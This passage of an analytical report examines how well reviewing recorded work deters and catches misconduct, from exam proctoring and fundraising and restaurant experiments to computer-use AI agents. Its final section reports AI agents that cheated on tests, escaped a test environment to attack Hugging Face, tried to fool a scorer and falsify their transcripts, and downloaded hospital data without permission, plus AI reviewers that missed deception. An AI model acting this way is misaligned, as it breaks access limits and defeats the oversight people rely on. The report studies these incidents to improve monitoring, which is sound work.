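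Teachers' experience is also inconclusive. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) surveyed 26 educators who used such tools. Eleven agreed that the tools reduced cheating and eleven disagreed. Only ten had ever seen their tool report possible cheating, which could mean that students were honest or that the tools missed cheating.

### How many alerts anyone reviewed

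People often cite, and often misquote, two figures as evidence that proctoring flags are neglected: 11% from the company ProctorU and 14% from an audit of the University of Iowa.

Iowa's auditors examined online courses from autumn 2019. The university's online education department had offered to review Proctorio alerts for instructors, but 73% declined, and they reviewed only 14% of the alerts in their courses. For the 27% who accepted, the department reviewed more than 90%. These details come from Miller's (2020) article in the Cedar Rapids *Gazette*, *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*. The official summary, in the Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020), recommends consistent review of alerts but gives no percentages.

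The 14% is therefore a share of alerts, and only in courses where the instructor had turned down help. ProctorU (2021) described it as a share of flagged test sessions, and Inside Higher Ed as a share of faculty members. A session can contain several alerts, so an instructor who opened only the most serious alert in each session would have reviewed every session but only a small share of the alerts. Similarly, if every instructor reviewed a few alerts, the share of faculty members who reviewed any would be 100%, even if most alerts went unreviewed.

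The 14% is also too low for the university as a whole. If the two groups of courses produced similar numbers of alerts per instructor, staff reviewed about a third of all alerts.

Instructors had the same kind of alerts as the department but reviewed far fewer, probably because review was an extra chore for them and an assigned job for the department. The courses may have differed in other ways, and a department that opens 90% of alerts might still misjudge many of them. Iowa addressed the neglect by making departmental review the default, so instructors no longer had to ask for it.

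### Why ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring

In May 2021 ProctorU announced that it would stop selling proctoring without a trained human proctor, and said that schools and testing authorities had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. Its founder, Jarrod Morgan, told Inside Higher Ed that about 10% of faculty members reviewed the video, which is a share of faculty rather than of sessions. In the announcement, the company didn't say how many sessions or customers the 11% was based on, or how many of the reviewed sessions contained violations.

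ProctorU gave three reasons for its decision. Customers did not consistently review the flags, the software could implicate innocent people, and reviewing took too much of instructors' time. A barking dog or a student rubbing tired eyes could set off a flag. The company also estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours. Even that workload allows only 3.6 minutes per student, which assumes that the instructor skips most of the video. Watching all of it at normal speed would take 150 hours.

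ProctorU had a commercial interest in this argument. It had told six US senators in a letter that live human proctors already supervised nearly 95% of its sessions (ProctorU, 2020), so dropping the rest cost it relatively little business. Doing so also gave the company a reason to move customers from a cheaper service to a more expensive one, and allowed it to criticise rivals that relied more on software. Morgan told Inside Higher Ed that a significant number of colleges had chosen the cheaper service, which is consistent with the 95% figure if each ran only a few sessions.

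The company's commercial interest justifies caution about the 11% figure, but not dismissing it. The company admitted that customers had largely ignored the output of a product it sold, and Iowa's auditors independently found a similar problem with a competitor's product.

Under the new arrangement, the software would still flag sessions. A trained proctor would watch the exam live or review it afterwards, and a second person would have to confirm any suspicious behaviour before the instructor received a report, according to Higher Ed Dive. This would spare instructors from dealing with false alarms, such as those caused by barking dogs, but would not catch cheating that both the software and the proctor miss.

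### The October 2020 California bar exam

California held its bar exam, which people must pass to practise law there, online for the first time. Unlike in Iowa, officials followed up the flags, but there were thousands of them.

ExamSoft's software flagged behaviour such as looking away from the screen, and food or a phone in view (Bloomberg Tax, *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating*, 2020). A human proctor also reviewed the recording, and the state bar then did its own review (Bloomberg Tax, *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*). Candidates still under suspicion received a formal notice and could reply in writing. Managers reviewed their videos again and upheld a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation (Bloomberg Law, *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar*, 2020).

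The numbers below come from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

| Stage, as of 8 January 2021 | People | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Notice upheld | 47 | 0.5% |
| Notice still pending | 6 | 0.07% |

The bar had upheld one case for every 68 people flagged. Even if the flags had caught every candidate who broke the rules, they would have narrowed the search only from 8,920 people to 3,190. The published figures don't cover violations among the 5,730 candidates who weren't flagged, so it is not known whether the flags missed any.

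The 47 upheld cases were rule violations, which did not necessarily involve cheating. They included having an electronic device in the room, leaving the camera's view, and having food or drink, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). Some of the others may also have been guilty, but with too little evidence against them to meet the bar's standard.

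The bar said that staff had made an initial review of the flags before the notices went out, but Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the candidates, said that the bar had issued notices without human review to save time. Managers later dismissed 379 of the 432 notices (88%), which suggests that any initial review was rough at best. Some dismissals were to be expected, though, because the two stages applied different standards of evidence.

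Candidates who were wrongly flagged faced an accusation of misconduct at the start of their legal careers, while they were waiting for their results. Some notices concerned a microphone that had not worked or eyes that had moved out of the webcam's view, which a candidate might not have noticed during the exam. Joyce said her cleared clients were relieved but had suffered an "extra layer of drama".

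Other states using remote exams that month accused far fewer people. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 candidates, or 0.25%, and had closed nine of the cases without action. Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to 1,116 candidates. Florida's examiners reviewed every video that the software vendor had flagged and pursued what they called a relatively small number. California sent notices to 4.8% of candidates, about 19 times New York's rate of investigation.

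Californians probably did not break the rules 19 times as often. ExamSoft said it shared basic parameters for flagging with its clients and each jurisdiction decided what counted as a violation. The chief executive of Extegrity, a rival that had withdrawn from the remote exam, thought some states had probably ignored harmless behaviour, such as a glance off-screen, that others pursued. New York did not disclose how many candidates the software had flagged, so we cannot tell whether the software flagged fewer candidates there or the reviewers were more lenient.

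### Unequal errors

A flagging system can look tolerable on average and still make many more errors for some people than for others. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined the output of Respondus Monitor for about 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville. At least 1,500 universities use the product. It ranks each recording as low, medium or high priority for review, and it ranked 82% of the recordings in the study as low.

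Students with darker skin were significantly more likely than other students to get a medium or high priority. They averaged 6.1 flags per exam, compared with 1.9 for students with medium skin tones and 1.2 for those with lighter skin. The software flagged students with darker skin for 7.6% of their exam time, compared with 3.3% for the medium group and 1.6% for the lighter group. There was no overall difference between men and women, but women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged for review than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex.

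The darker-skinned group had only 41 students, and the researchers classified skin tone by eye from photographs. Some flags also recorded a broken internet connection or slow video, so face detection may not explain the whole gap. But a teacher who opened only the high-priority recordings would review a larger share of the darker-skinned students than of the others, and any cheating found among them would seem to confirm the ranking.

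A Dutch case shows how hard it is for one candidate to prove such a bias. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio repeatedly failed to recognise her face and that she had to sit with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found grounds to suspect discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to rebut them. The university maintained that login problems affected everyone. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) noted that the university had given no figures for other students' login times, and that an outside investigation commissioned for Proctorio was still not public.

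In its final ruling in 2023, the institute cleared the university of discriminating through the software but found that it had discriminated in handling the complaint (Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*). The case concerned access to the exam, so it doesn't establish whether Proctorio flagged Black students more often during the exam.

ProctorU told the senators that it had found no evidence of racial bias in its identity checks, and that 4.4 million tests in 2020 had produced fewer than 15 inquiries about facial recognition. The number of inquiries is a weak measure of errors, because many candidates with a problem would not write in, and someone who is flagged more often than classmates may never find out. ExamSoft promised accuracy regardless of race, gender or religion, but its published summary includes no error rates by group.

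### The reviewer's own errors

Makers of proctoring software usually respond to concerns about false flags by saying that a person checks them. ProctorU compares its software to a smoke detector, which leaves a human to decide whether there is a fire or just burnt toast. But candidates may look at an arbitrary spot while they think, and the video often contains too little information to distinguish this from reading notes. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) suggests that proctors could be less consistent in judging gaze than in judging plagiarism for this reason. Its system plots the candidate's estimated gaze throughout the exam and lets a proctor select a region to find the matching moments in the video. This reduces searching, but the proctor still has to guess what the candidate was looking at.

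People who check face recognition matches also miss some of the software's errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) asked people to judge pairs of photographs, including pairs of different people that software had wrongly matched. The reviewers accepted between 8.5% and 21% of these false matches, depending on how strict the software's threshold had been, and recognised only 67% of the genuine matches. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain tend to be harder for people to spot. An institution therefore cannot multiply the software's error rate by the reviewer's to get a very low combined rate, because that assumes the two kinds of error are independent.

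Reviewers can also be biased. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found signs that proctors were less likely to report violations by test takers of a similar nationality to their own than by others. Gender and age made no apparent difference. Decisions based on software signals may have been less prone to this bias than those based on human judgement alone, though the researchers want more evidence. Replacing software with people could therefore increase nationality bias, even if it reduced another kind of unfairness.

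Duolingo says that trained proctors individually review every session of its English test, and that they can pause the recording or change its speed. Reviewing every session solves the problem of unopened flags, but it doesn't show what share of cheating the proctors detect. Twente's staff also reviewed every student, at least briefly, and missed five of the six who had cheated.

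## Field experiments: whether checking delegated work deters misconduct

The Twente researchers told some students to cheat, so their trial could not show how many would have stayed honest for fear of review. To measure deterrence, an experimenter has to vary how much checking people expect and count violations by a method they don't know about. An American telephone fundraising company did both in 1994.

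### False pledges at a fundraising company

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues analysed the company's experiment in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (2002). The company's employees phoned people from 16 sites to ask for donations to non-profit organisations. They earned a base salary, plus a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus before the donations arrived, and its computers could not match an unpaid pledge to the worker who had reported it. Workers could therefore earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made.

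To limit this, the company called back a share of the supposed donors within hours. It counted a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. Donors who had pledged but changed their minds went into a separate category, which managers attributed to bad luck. At the end of each week, the company told workers and their supervisors about the bad pledges it had found and deducted them from the workers' pay. It rarely imposed further penalties, though a worker with an unusually large number of bad pledges could eventually lose the job.

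The deduction alone was a weak deterrent. If the company audits 10% of pledges, nine out of ten false ones still count towards the bonus, so a worker who risks only the deduction gains by cheating. Any further deterrence had to come from fear of dismissal or from conscience.

Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as necessary. Over the previous 60 weeks the company had cut the audit rate from 25% to 15% and then 10%. On 1 June 1994 it cut the rate to 5% at 12 sites. At the other four it raised the true rate to 25% but reported only some of the results, so staff saw a lower "visible rate". Where the visible rate was 2%, for example, workers and supervisors heard about only 2 in every 25 audits. Where it was zero, they heard about none, and the company deducted nothing. Partway through the 14 weeks, the company changed the visible rate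 at three of these four sites.

Neither the workers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. Workers had known about the call-backs since they were hired, but the company never told them the rate, so they had to infer it from their pay deductions.

When the visible rate was zero, the ratio of suspicious to verified pledges in the following week was 0.03 higher than at a visible rate of 25%. The average ratio was 0.02. A full-time worker brought in about 160 pledges a week, so the increase meant about five more suspicious pledges per worker that week.

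The results for low rates above zero are less consistent. A visible rate of 2% raised the ratio by 0.006. A rate of 5% raised it by 0.019 across all sites but by only 0.008 at the four experimental sites. A rate of zero clearly produced the most cheating, but these figures do not show whether 2% is enough.

### Which workers took advantage

Nagin and colleagues surveyed 156 workers at the four sites before the workers could have noticed any change. The researchers then used the hidden 25% audit to count the suspicious pledges these workers made in the week before and the week after they first saw the new visible rate.

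| Visible audit rate | Workers surveyed | Suspicious pledges, week before | Suspicious pledges, week after | Workers who made more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| 10% | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |

At the zero-rate site, 16 of the 39 workers made more suspicious pledges and the other 23 did not. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because some workers' suspicious pledges will rise from one week to the next by chance. At the site where staff still saw a 10% rate, and so had no reason to change their behaviour, 9 of 27 workers also made more.

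The size of the increases is stronger evidence. At the zero-rate site, the 21 workers who had made a suspicious pledge in the first week and heard nothing about it averaged 5.3 suspicious pledges in the second week, while the other 18 averaged 0.7. Cases of donors changing their minds, which workers could not fake for gain, fell from 40 to 27 at that site, so a bad week with donors does not explain the increase.

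Across the four sites, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 1.27 more the next week. People who cheat every week would produce a similar pattern even if they had noticed nothing. Nagin and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only the differences in visible rates that the company had imposed. Over the whole experiment, this estimate was between 0.7 and 0.8, smaller but still substantial.

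Workers noticed the change surprisingly quickly. Suppose someone reports 120 real pledges and four false ones a week, and the company audits 10%. Nagin and colleagues calculate that this worker has a 0.25 chance of a week with no reported suspicious pledges, so one such week is little evidence that the checks have stopped. But the chance that three of these workers all have such a week is only 0.016, so if it happens and they tell each other, they can guess that the checks have stopped.

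The calculation assumes that the company misreads 8% of real pledges as suspicious. That seems high, since suspicious pledges of all kinds averaged only about 2% of verified ones. At 2%, the chance of a clean week is about one in two. A worker who talked to nobody would then need around five clean weeks to be reasonably sure.

Workers' attitudes towards the company also mattered. A survey asked whether it cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among workers whose attitudes were below the median, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 1.60 more, compared with 0.89 among the rest. The survey came before the experiment, so the experiment cannot have caused these attitudes. But the company did not vary how it treated people, and workers who had long been cheating may think badly of their employer partly to excuse themselves.

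Fear of dismissal explains less than economists might expect. Workers who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job had more to lose, yet they responded more strongly to getting away with a false pledge than workers who thought it would be easy (1.31 against 0.73). Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of the workers who expected difficulty did so because they knew they had poor self-control or weak skills.

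The company audited outcomes by asking donors whether their pledges were real, so its auditors never had to listen to the original calls. This is closer to matching a bot's invoices with suppliers' statements than to a quality team's reviews of recordings. It probably catches a larger share of the violations it examines, so reviewing recordings at the same rate should deter less misconduct.

Workers at the zero-rate site stopped hearing about audits and stopped losing pay for false pledges at the same time. The results therefore show the combined effect of removing visible checking and its penalty, but not how much being watched matters on its own.

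### Till records in 392 restaurants

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied checks on records of the work itself. Their data covered 392 American restaurants in five chains from March 2010 to February 2012. During that period, every restaurant adopted Restaurant Guard, a program that searches the till's transaction log for signs of theft and sends the manager a weekly report naming the servers involved.

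In the most common theft, after a customer pays cash for a drink, the server moves the drink to the bill of another table that ordered the same one. The server then reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference. The software flags only blatant cases, because a false accusation is damaging. It found an average of $108 in theft a week per restaurant, and managers believed that the true losses were much larger.

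The dates when restaurants adopted the software depended on the installers' schedule and had little relation to earlier theft or sales, though adoption was not random. The vendor also ran the software on older records, so the researchers could see thefts from before the managers received any reports.

Once the reports began, flagged theft fell by about $23 a week, or 22%. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and drink sales by 10.5%. The fall in theft did not fade after the first few weeks. It was just as large when the researchers followed the same servers over time, so replacing dishonest staff with honest ones does not explain it.

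Managers fired few people. About 13% of servers' working weeks contained a flagged theft, or roughly two servers per restaurant in any week, and training replacements is expensive. Most managers announced the new system or let word of it leak out. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report named them, so they probably quit.

The 22% may overstate the fall in theft. Once servers knew that the software examined the till, some may have switched to thefts that the till doesn't record, such as taking food from the storeroom. The rise in revenue suggests the opposite, but it is more than 100 times the fall in flagged theft and is hard to interpret. Pierce and colleagues think that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, which rose slightly as a share of the bill. Some of the extra revenue could also be cash that servers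 had been stealing without being flagged.

The restaurants began receiving weekly productivity rankings of their servers at the same time. Bartenders, whom the system did not rank, had similar sales gains, so the rankings are an unlikely explanation. In the version published in *Management Science*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) consider other possibilities, including that staff sensed closer oversight in general.

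### Body cameras in Washington

The largest randomised test of recording found no deterrent effect. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the police department in Washington, DC, which gave cameras to 1,189 randomly chosen officers and none to another 1,035. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers followed the assignment.

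The researchers compared the two groups over about seven months and converted the results to yearly rates. Among officers in the seven police districts, those with cameras used force slightly more often, by 74 incidents a year per 1,000 officers, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Civilian complaints and arrests for disorderly conduct did not differ significantly either.

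Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations for the lack of effect. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras. Street cameras and bystanders' phones may already have been recording them, although the researchers also found no effect at night, when fewer of these are around. Officers with and without cameras also attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras could have influenced both groups. But use of force and complaints against officers didn't change in either group when the cameras arrived.

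Another possible reason is that officers assumed nobody would watch most of the video unless someone complained. The volume made that a reasonable assumption. At 11 minutes each, an officer's 665 videos a year come to about 120 hours. The total for all 1,189 officers is roughly 145,000 hours, which would take about 90 full-time staff to watch at normal speed.

The outcomes were also less specific measures of misconduct than a false pledge or a stolen drink. Much police force is lawful, and an officer who believes that an arrest requires force has no reason to avoid it on camera. The trial also did not test whether video helps to settle a complaint afterwards. In earlier randomised trials elsewhere, force rose at some sites and fell at others, so Washington's result does not prove that cameras never deter misconduct.

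### Exam scores with and without a camera

If remote proctoring deters cheating, scores should fall when students know a camera is on. *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) compared 147 students in nine sections of an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. After allowing for differences in the tests, students scored 17 percentage points lower with video proctoring.

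Anxiety could also lower scores. *The effects of privacy-non-invasive interventions on cheating prevention and user experience* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which students reported more test anxiety under remote proctoring, and others that link such anxiety to worse performance. An honest student who panics could therefore lose as many marks as a student whom proctoring deters from cheating.

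The time students took helps a little to separate the two. They used 20% of the allotted time on proctored tests and 41% on unproctored ones. Looking up answers takes time, so the difference fits deterrence well, but a student who dislikes being filmed may also hurry to finish.

The comparison is also limited because instructors chose which tests to proctor, and Alessio and colleagues did not measure cheating. They cite three earlier studies that found no difference in marks between supervised and unsupervised tests. The 17-point difference suggests that proctoring affects marks, and less cheating is the most likely reason on a test of memorised terms.

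Even if deterrence explained the whole difference, that would not show that unreviewed recordings deter misconduct. Three of the four instructors who used proctoring had a service in which two trained proctors reviewed every recording.

### A reminder, a warning and a monitoring message

Mukherjee and colleagues measured cheating directly. They paid 997 people in Britain £2 each to take a five-question maths test online, with a £15 bonus for getting every question right. All had agreed not to search the internet for answers. The researchers had posted the questions on searchable websites that gave each visitor a different wrong answer. Anyone who entered one of these answers had almost certainly cheated, and the method worked even if they had searched on another device.

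From the second question onwards, participants saw one of three messages or none, chosen at random.

| Message during the test | Participants | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 255 | 21.2% |
| Reminder of the honour code | 244 | 11.9% |
| Warning of punishment | 253 | 13.1% |
| Notice of live monitoring | 245 | 15.5% |

The honour-code reminder had the best result, but its lead over the other messages could easily be chance. Only the monitoring notice showed no statistically significant difference from the control group. Earlier studies had found warnings more effective than honour codes. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement, because they showed the reminder during the test instead of beforehand.

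The monitoring notice did change how people cheated. Of those who cheated after seeing it, 61% switched to another browser to find the answers, a significantly higher share than in the control group. One participant said the notice was a reminder to search on a separate device. Some traders similarly moved their conversations to private phones.

Participants were poor judges of which message worked. Among those who remembered their message, 32% of the monitoring group said it had stopped them from cheating, compared with 16% of those reminded of the honour code. An employer who asks staff whether monitoring keeps them honest could be misled too.

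The stakes were low and nobody faced a real penalty, so someone who might lose a job or a degree could respond differently to both monitoring and an appeal to honour. Still, a short appeal to honour, which required no extra recording, prevented at least as much cheating as announcing surveillance.

### The conditions for deterrence

Checking deters misconduct only if people know about it, and they seem to learn this mostly from experience. The site where fundraisers cheated most had a true audit rate of 25%, five times the rate at the 12 ordinary sites. The company was finding the false pledges but telling nobody, so the audits deterred no one. A contact centre could make the same mistake by reviewing calls carefully but sending the scores only to senior managers.

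The checks also need visible consequences, though these don't have to be severe. The fundraisers usually lost only credit for the pledge, and most restaurant managers did little more than let servers know about the software. By contrast, the monitoring notice in the online test mentioned no consequences, and LIBOR traders who wrote their requests in chats with many colleagues had seen managers tolerate such requests.

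Finally, the deterrence inequality implies that the review rate has to be above zero, but none of these studies establishes how high it must be. In the restaurants, software examined every transaction, and the fundraising company's results are too uneven to identify a minimum.

If a supervisor questions one worker about a recorded refund, colleagues will probably hear about it, so a single review may deter many people. News that the reviews have stopped will spread the same way and can weaken that deterrence. People who work alone at home may take longer to learn that reviews are happening or have stopped.

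### The cost to trust and motivation

Some theorists argue that checking can also make people less honest, because closely monitored workers infer that their managers expect them to cheat, which weakens their own motives for behaving well. This effect did not dominate at the fundraising company, where false pledges increased when visible checks were removed. Even after more than a year of audits, 81% of the workers surveyed there agreed that it was a good place to work.

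Other workers may resent monitoring more, and researchers have linked monitoring to stress and lower job satisfaction. Ravid, White and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* and found that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. The restaurants' software had a clear purpose, so their higher sales don't contradict this finding. But there is little evidence that recording every screen without a specific purpose raises output.

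Monitoring burdens some people who have done nothing wrong. In the online test, participants worried that the system would accuse them falsely, and one felt that the researchers did not trust them. Standard questionnaires showed no significant effect on mood or confidence, so these reactions may have been mild for most people. In the medical terminology course, 15 of the 80 students in sections with proctored tests dropped out, compared with 7 of the 100 in the other sections. Nobody asked them why, but some may have left because they could no longer cheat, and others because they disliked being filmed at home.

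An employer can also reduce the temptation to misbehave instead of increasing checks. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another experiment, covering more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls, in a call centre that contacted donors. Paying workers for their performance relative to one another raised output compared with a fixed wage, but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. A firm with a similar bonus scheme may prevent more misconduct by changing the scheme than by reviewing more recordings.

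The fundraising company could have made false pledges worthless to its workers by paying bonuses only on donations that arrived. But its chief executive thought it wrong to make workers bear the risk of donors not paying, and expected that delaying bonuses by weeks or months would weaken the incentive to find real pledges.

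## How far the evidence carries over to AI agents

Fundraisers reported fewer false pledges while their company visibly checked them, and restaurant servers stole less once their managers received weekly reports. A computer-use agent has no pay to lose, so those results may not apply to it. The findings on sampling, missed faults and unopened flags depend less on the worker's motives, so they could carry over better.

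### What an agent's record contains

Directions on Microsoft's *Enhancements Could Break Down Agent Adoption Barriers* (2026), an analyst report, likens the computer-use feature in Copilot Studio to RPA, since both work through the screens of ordinary programs. But the agent's record is much fuller than a bot's default log. According to Microsoft, it includes screenshots, reasoning messages, the position of each click, the websites and programs the agent opened, the credentials it used, how many times it asked a person for help, and its instructions. If an agent had posted Hartley Ltd's invoices to the wrong account, a reviewer could see it pick Hartley & Sons from the search results and check whether anyone had told it how to choose.

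Customers can extend the seven-day storage period for detailed logs indefinitely, and Microsoft advertises this option to firms with regulatory requirements. They can also export a session for an auditor. But the logs use up the customer's storage allowance, which gives a firm some reason to leave the period short.

The review rate for computer-use agents is unknown. Microsoft's documentation explains how to open a session replay but not how often customers do so, and no maker seems to have published a figure. GSA's bot custodians never carried out their weekly log reviews, so a firm's written policy would not show how often reviews take place either.

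Even a complete replay may not explain a fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into the system itself (such as its training data), the context (such as malicious text on a web page) and the agent's reasoning (such as a misunderstood request). A replay could show a reviewer the malicious text or the misunderstanding, but it would not show a fault in training. The paper therefore recommends that investigators also get documentation of the system and of the tools the agent used.

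### Copies of one model

Workers differ, so a contact centre has to sample each one's work separately to score them. A usable score for one worker took 64 reviews, so a team of 40 would need 2,560. If 40 copies of an agent use the same model and instructions and handle similar cases, 64 reviews spread across them give an equally precise score, because the copies are in effect one worker.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured misconduct for whole models in this way. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger thezvi, says the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. At those rates, a reviewer would have to check 37 random sessions from the first model, or 23 from the second, for a 95% chance of seeing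 at least one attempt. An agent handling an office's refund queue may cheat much less often than a model taking a difficult test.

However, copies of a model do not all act alike. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when many of them escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some agents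 refused, and that one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

A reviewer who picked two sessions at random from the group of 533 would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Sessions that ended two days earlier would have shown plenty of cheating but no attack, because the attack grew out of messages the agents exchanged later. The formula for independent draws does not account for agents that influence one another.

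An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A fault that becomes a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as many random reviews to find, so a sample drawn under one set of instructions can badly mislead reviewers about how the agent behaves under another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards, so they probably misbehaved far more than an office's agents would.

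The misconduct also clustered around tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. An office could therefore start by reviewing sessions in which the agent had no proper way to finish, for example because it could not find the customer's order.

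A sample of an agent's sessions stops being informative when someone changes the model or its instructions. To rely on an earlier sample, a firm needs a reliable log of changes, as it does for the automated controls that auditors test. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to some Copilot Studio settings did not produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. A firm with such a gap in its logs could keep relying on 300 clean sessions without knowing that the agent had since changed.

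### Software as the reviewer

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts from the break-in, more than anyone could read in full. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was three million tokens, or roughly 2.2 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for one transcript, and the whole set would take some 120 full-time staff a year. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to other AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

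The investigation would have been impossible in that time without the AI reviewers, but they were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

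These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Human reviewers can agree on a wrong score because they share a blind spot, and a model reviewing copies of itself may share their blind spots too. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by the reviewers but were not confident they would have detected it.

Graders, the AI models that mark other models' work during training and testing, have failed too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. The grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the misconduct. In October 2026, another grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

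Firms that let software read every session therefore still need people to check random samples of the unflagged ones. The software's results also depend on how strictly it applies its criteria. At least 20% of the agents in the METR investigation showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, but looser criteria had put the share at around 50%. The software found 96 transcripts that agents had partly falsified, about 7% of the total, and the investigators then came across others it had missed.

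OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on recordings of the break-in and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company's summary doesn't give a false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many innocent sessions staff would also have had to check.

Automated review can find faults that no customer would report. OpenAI uses AI models to look for misconduct across millions of conversations, and some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to users. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. Worsening mood can therefore help a team choose what to review, but a team that relied on it alone could miss most violations. If the mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, reviewing only the 1,000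 would find 20 violations and miss 90.

### Whether an agent responds to being watched

Research published in 2025 found that leading models can often detect when they are being tested. Such a model could behave better in tests than in real work, so a clean test result is less reassuring than a clean result from ordinary sessions that contain no sign of a test.

The Hugging Face agents responded strongly to a review that did not exist. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to get the answers to their test tasks by cheating. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Many of them then looked for ways to deceive the scorer or falsify their transcripts, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents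 could have submitted the stolen answers on the first day.

A person who expects to be caught may give up or try to hide, as some participants in the online maths test did when they switched to another browser. These agents mostly tried to hide. Where an agent can affect its own record, an employer should not assume that telling it about a review will make it behave better. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer, not people, so it is unclear how they would have responded to a human reviewer.

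The agents did not seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, although anyone who read it could see what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on this reasoning, so nothing a model wrote there would have lowered its reward. If that is right, the reasoning is useful to reviewers partly because nobody has used it to penalise the model.

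Penalties can also change a model between sessions through training, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in an essay quoted by Forlini that if the grader misses a successful cheat, it rewards the cheating, which then becomes more common. The outcome was similar at the fundraising company, where workers claimed more false pledges after a week in which nobody had reported their earlier ones. The similarity ends there, since training can alter a model without any fear of being caught.

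An office that uses a finished agent usually has no such influence over it. If a supervisor finds a wrong refund in Monday's recordings, the agent will make the same mistake on Tuesday unless someone changes its instructions, limits what it can do or gets the maker to retrain it. But one good correction reaches every copy at once, whereas a contact centre has to coach 40 workers separately.

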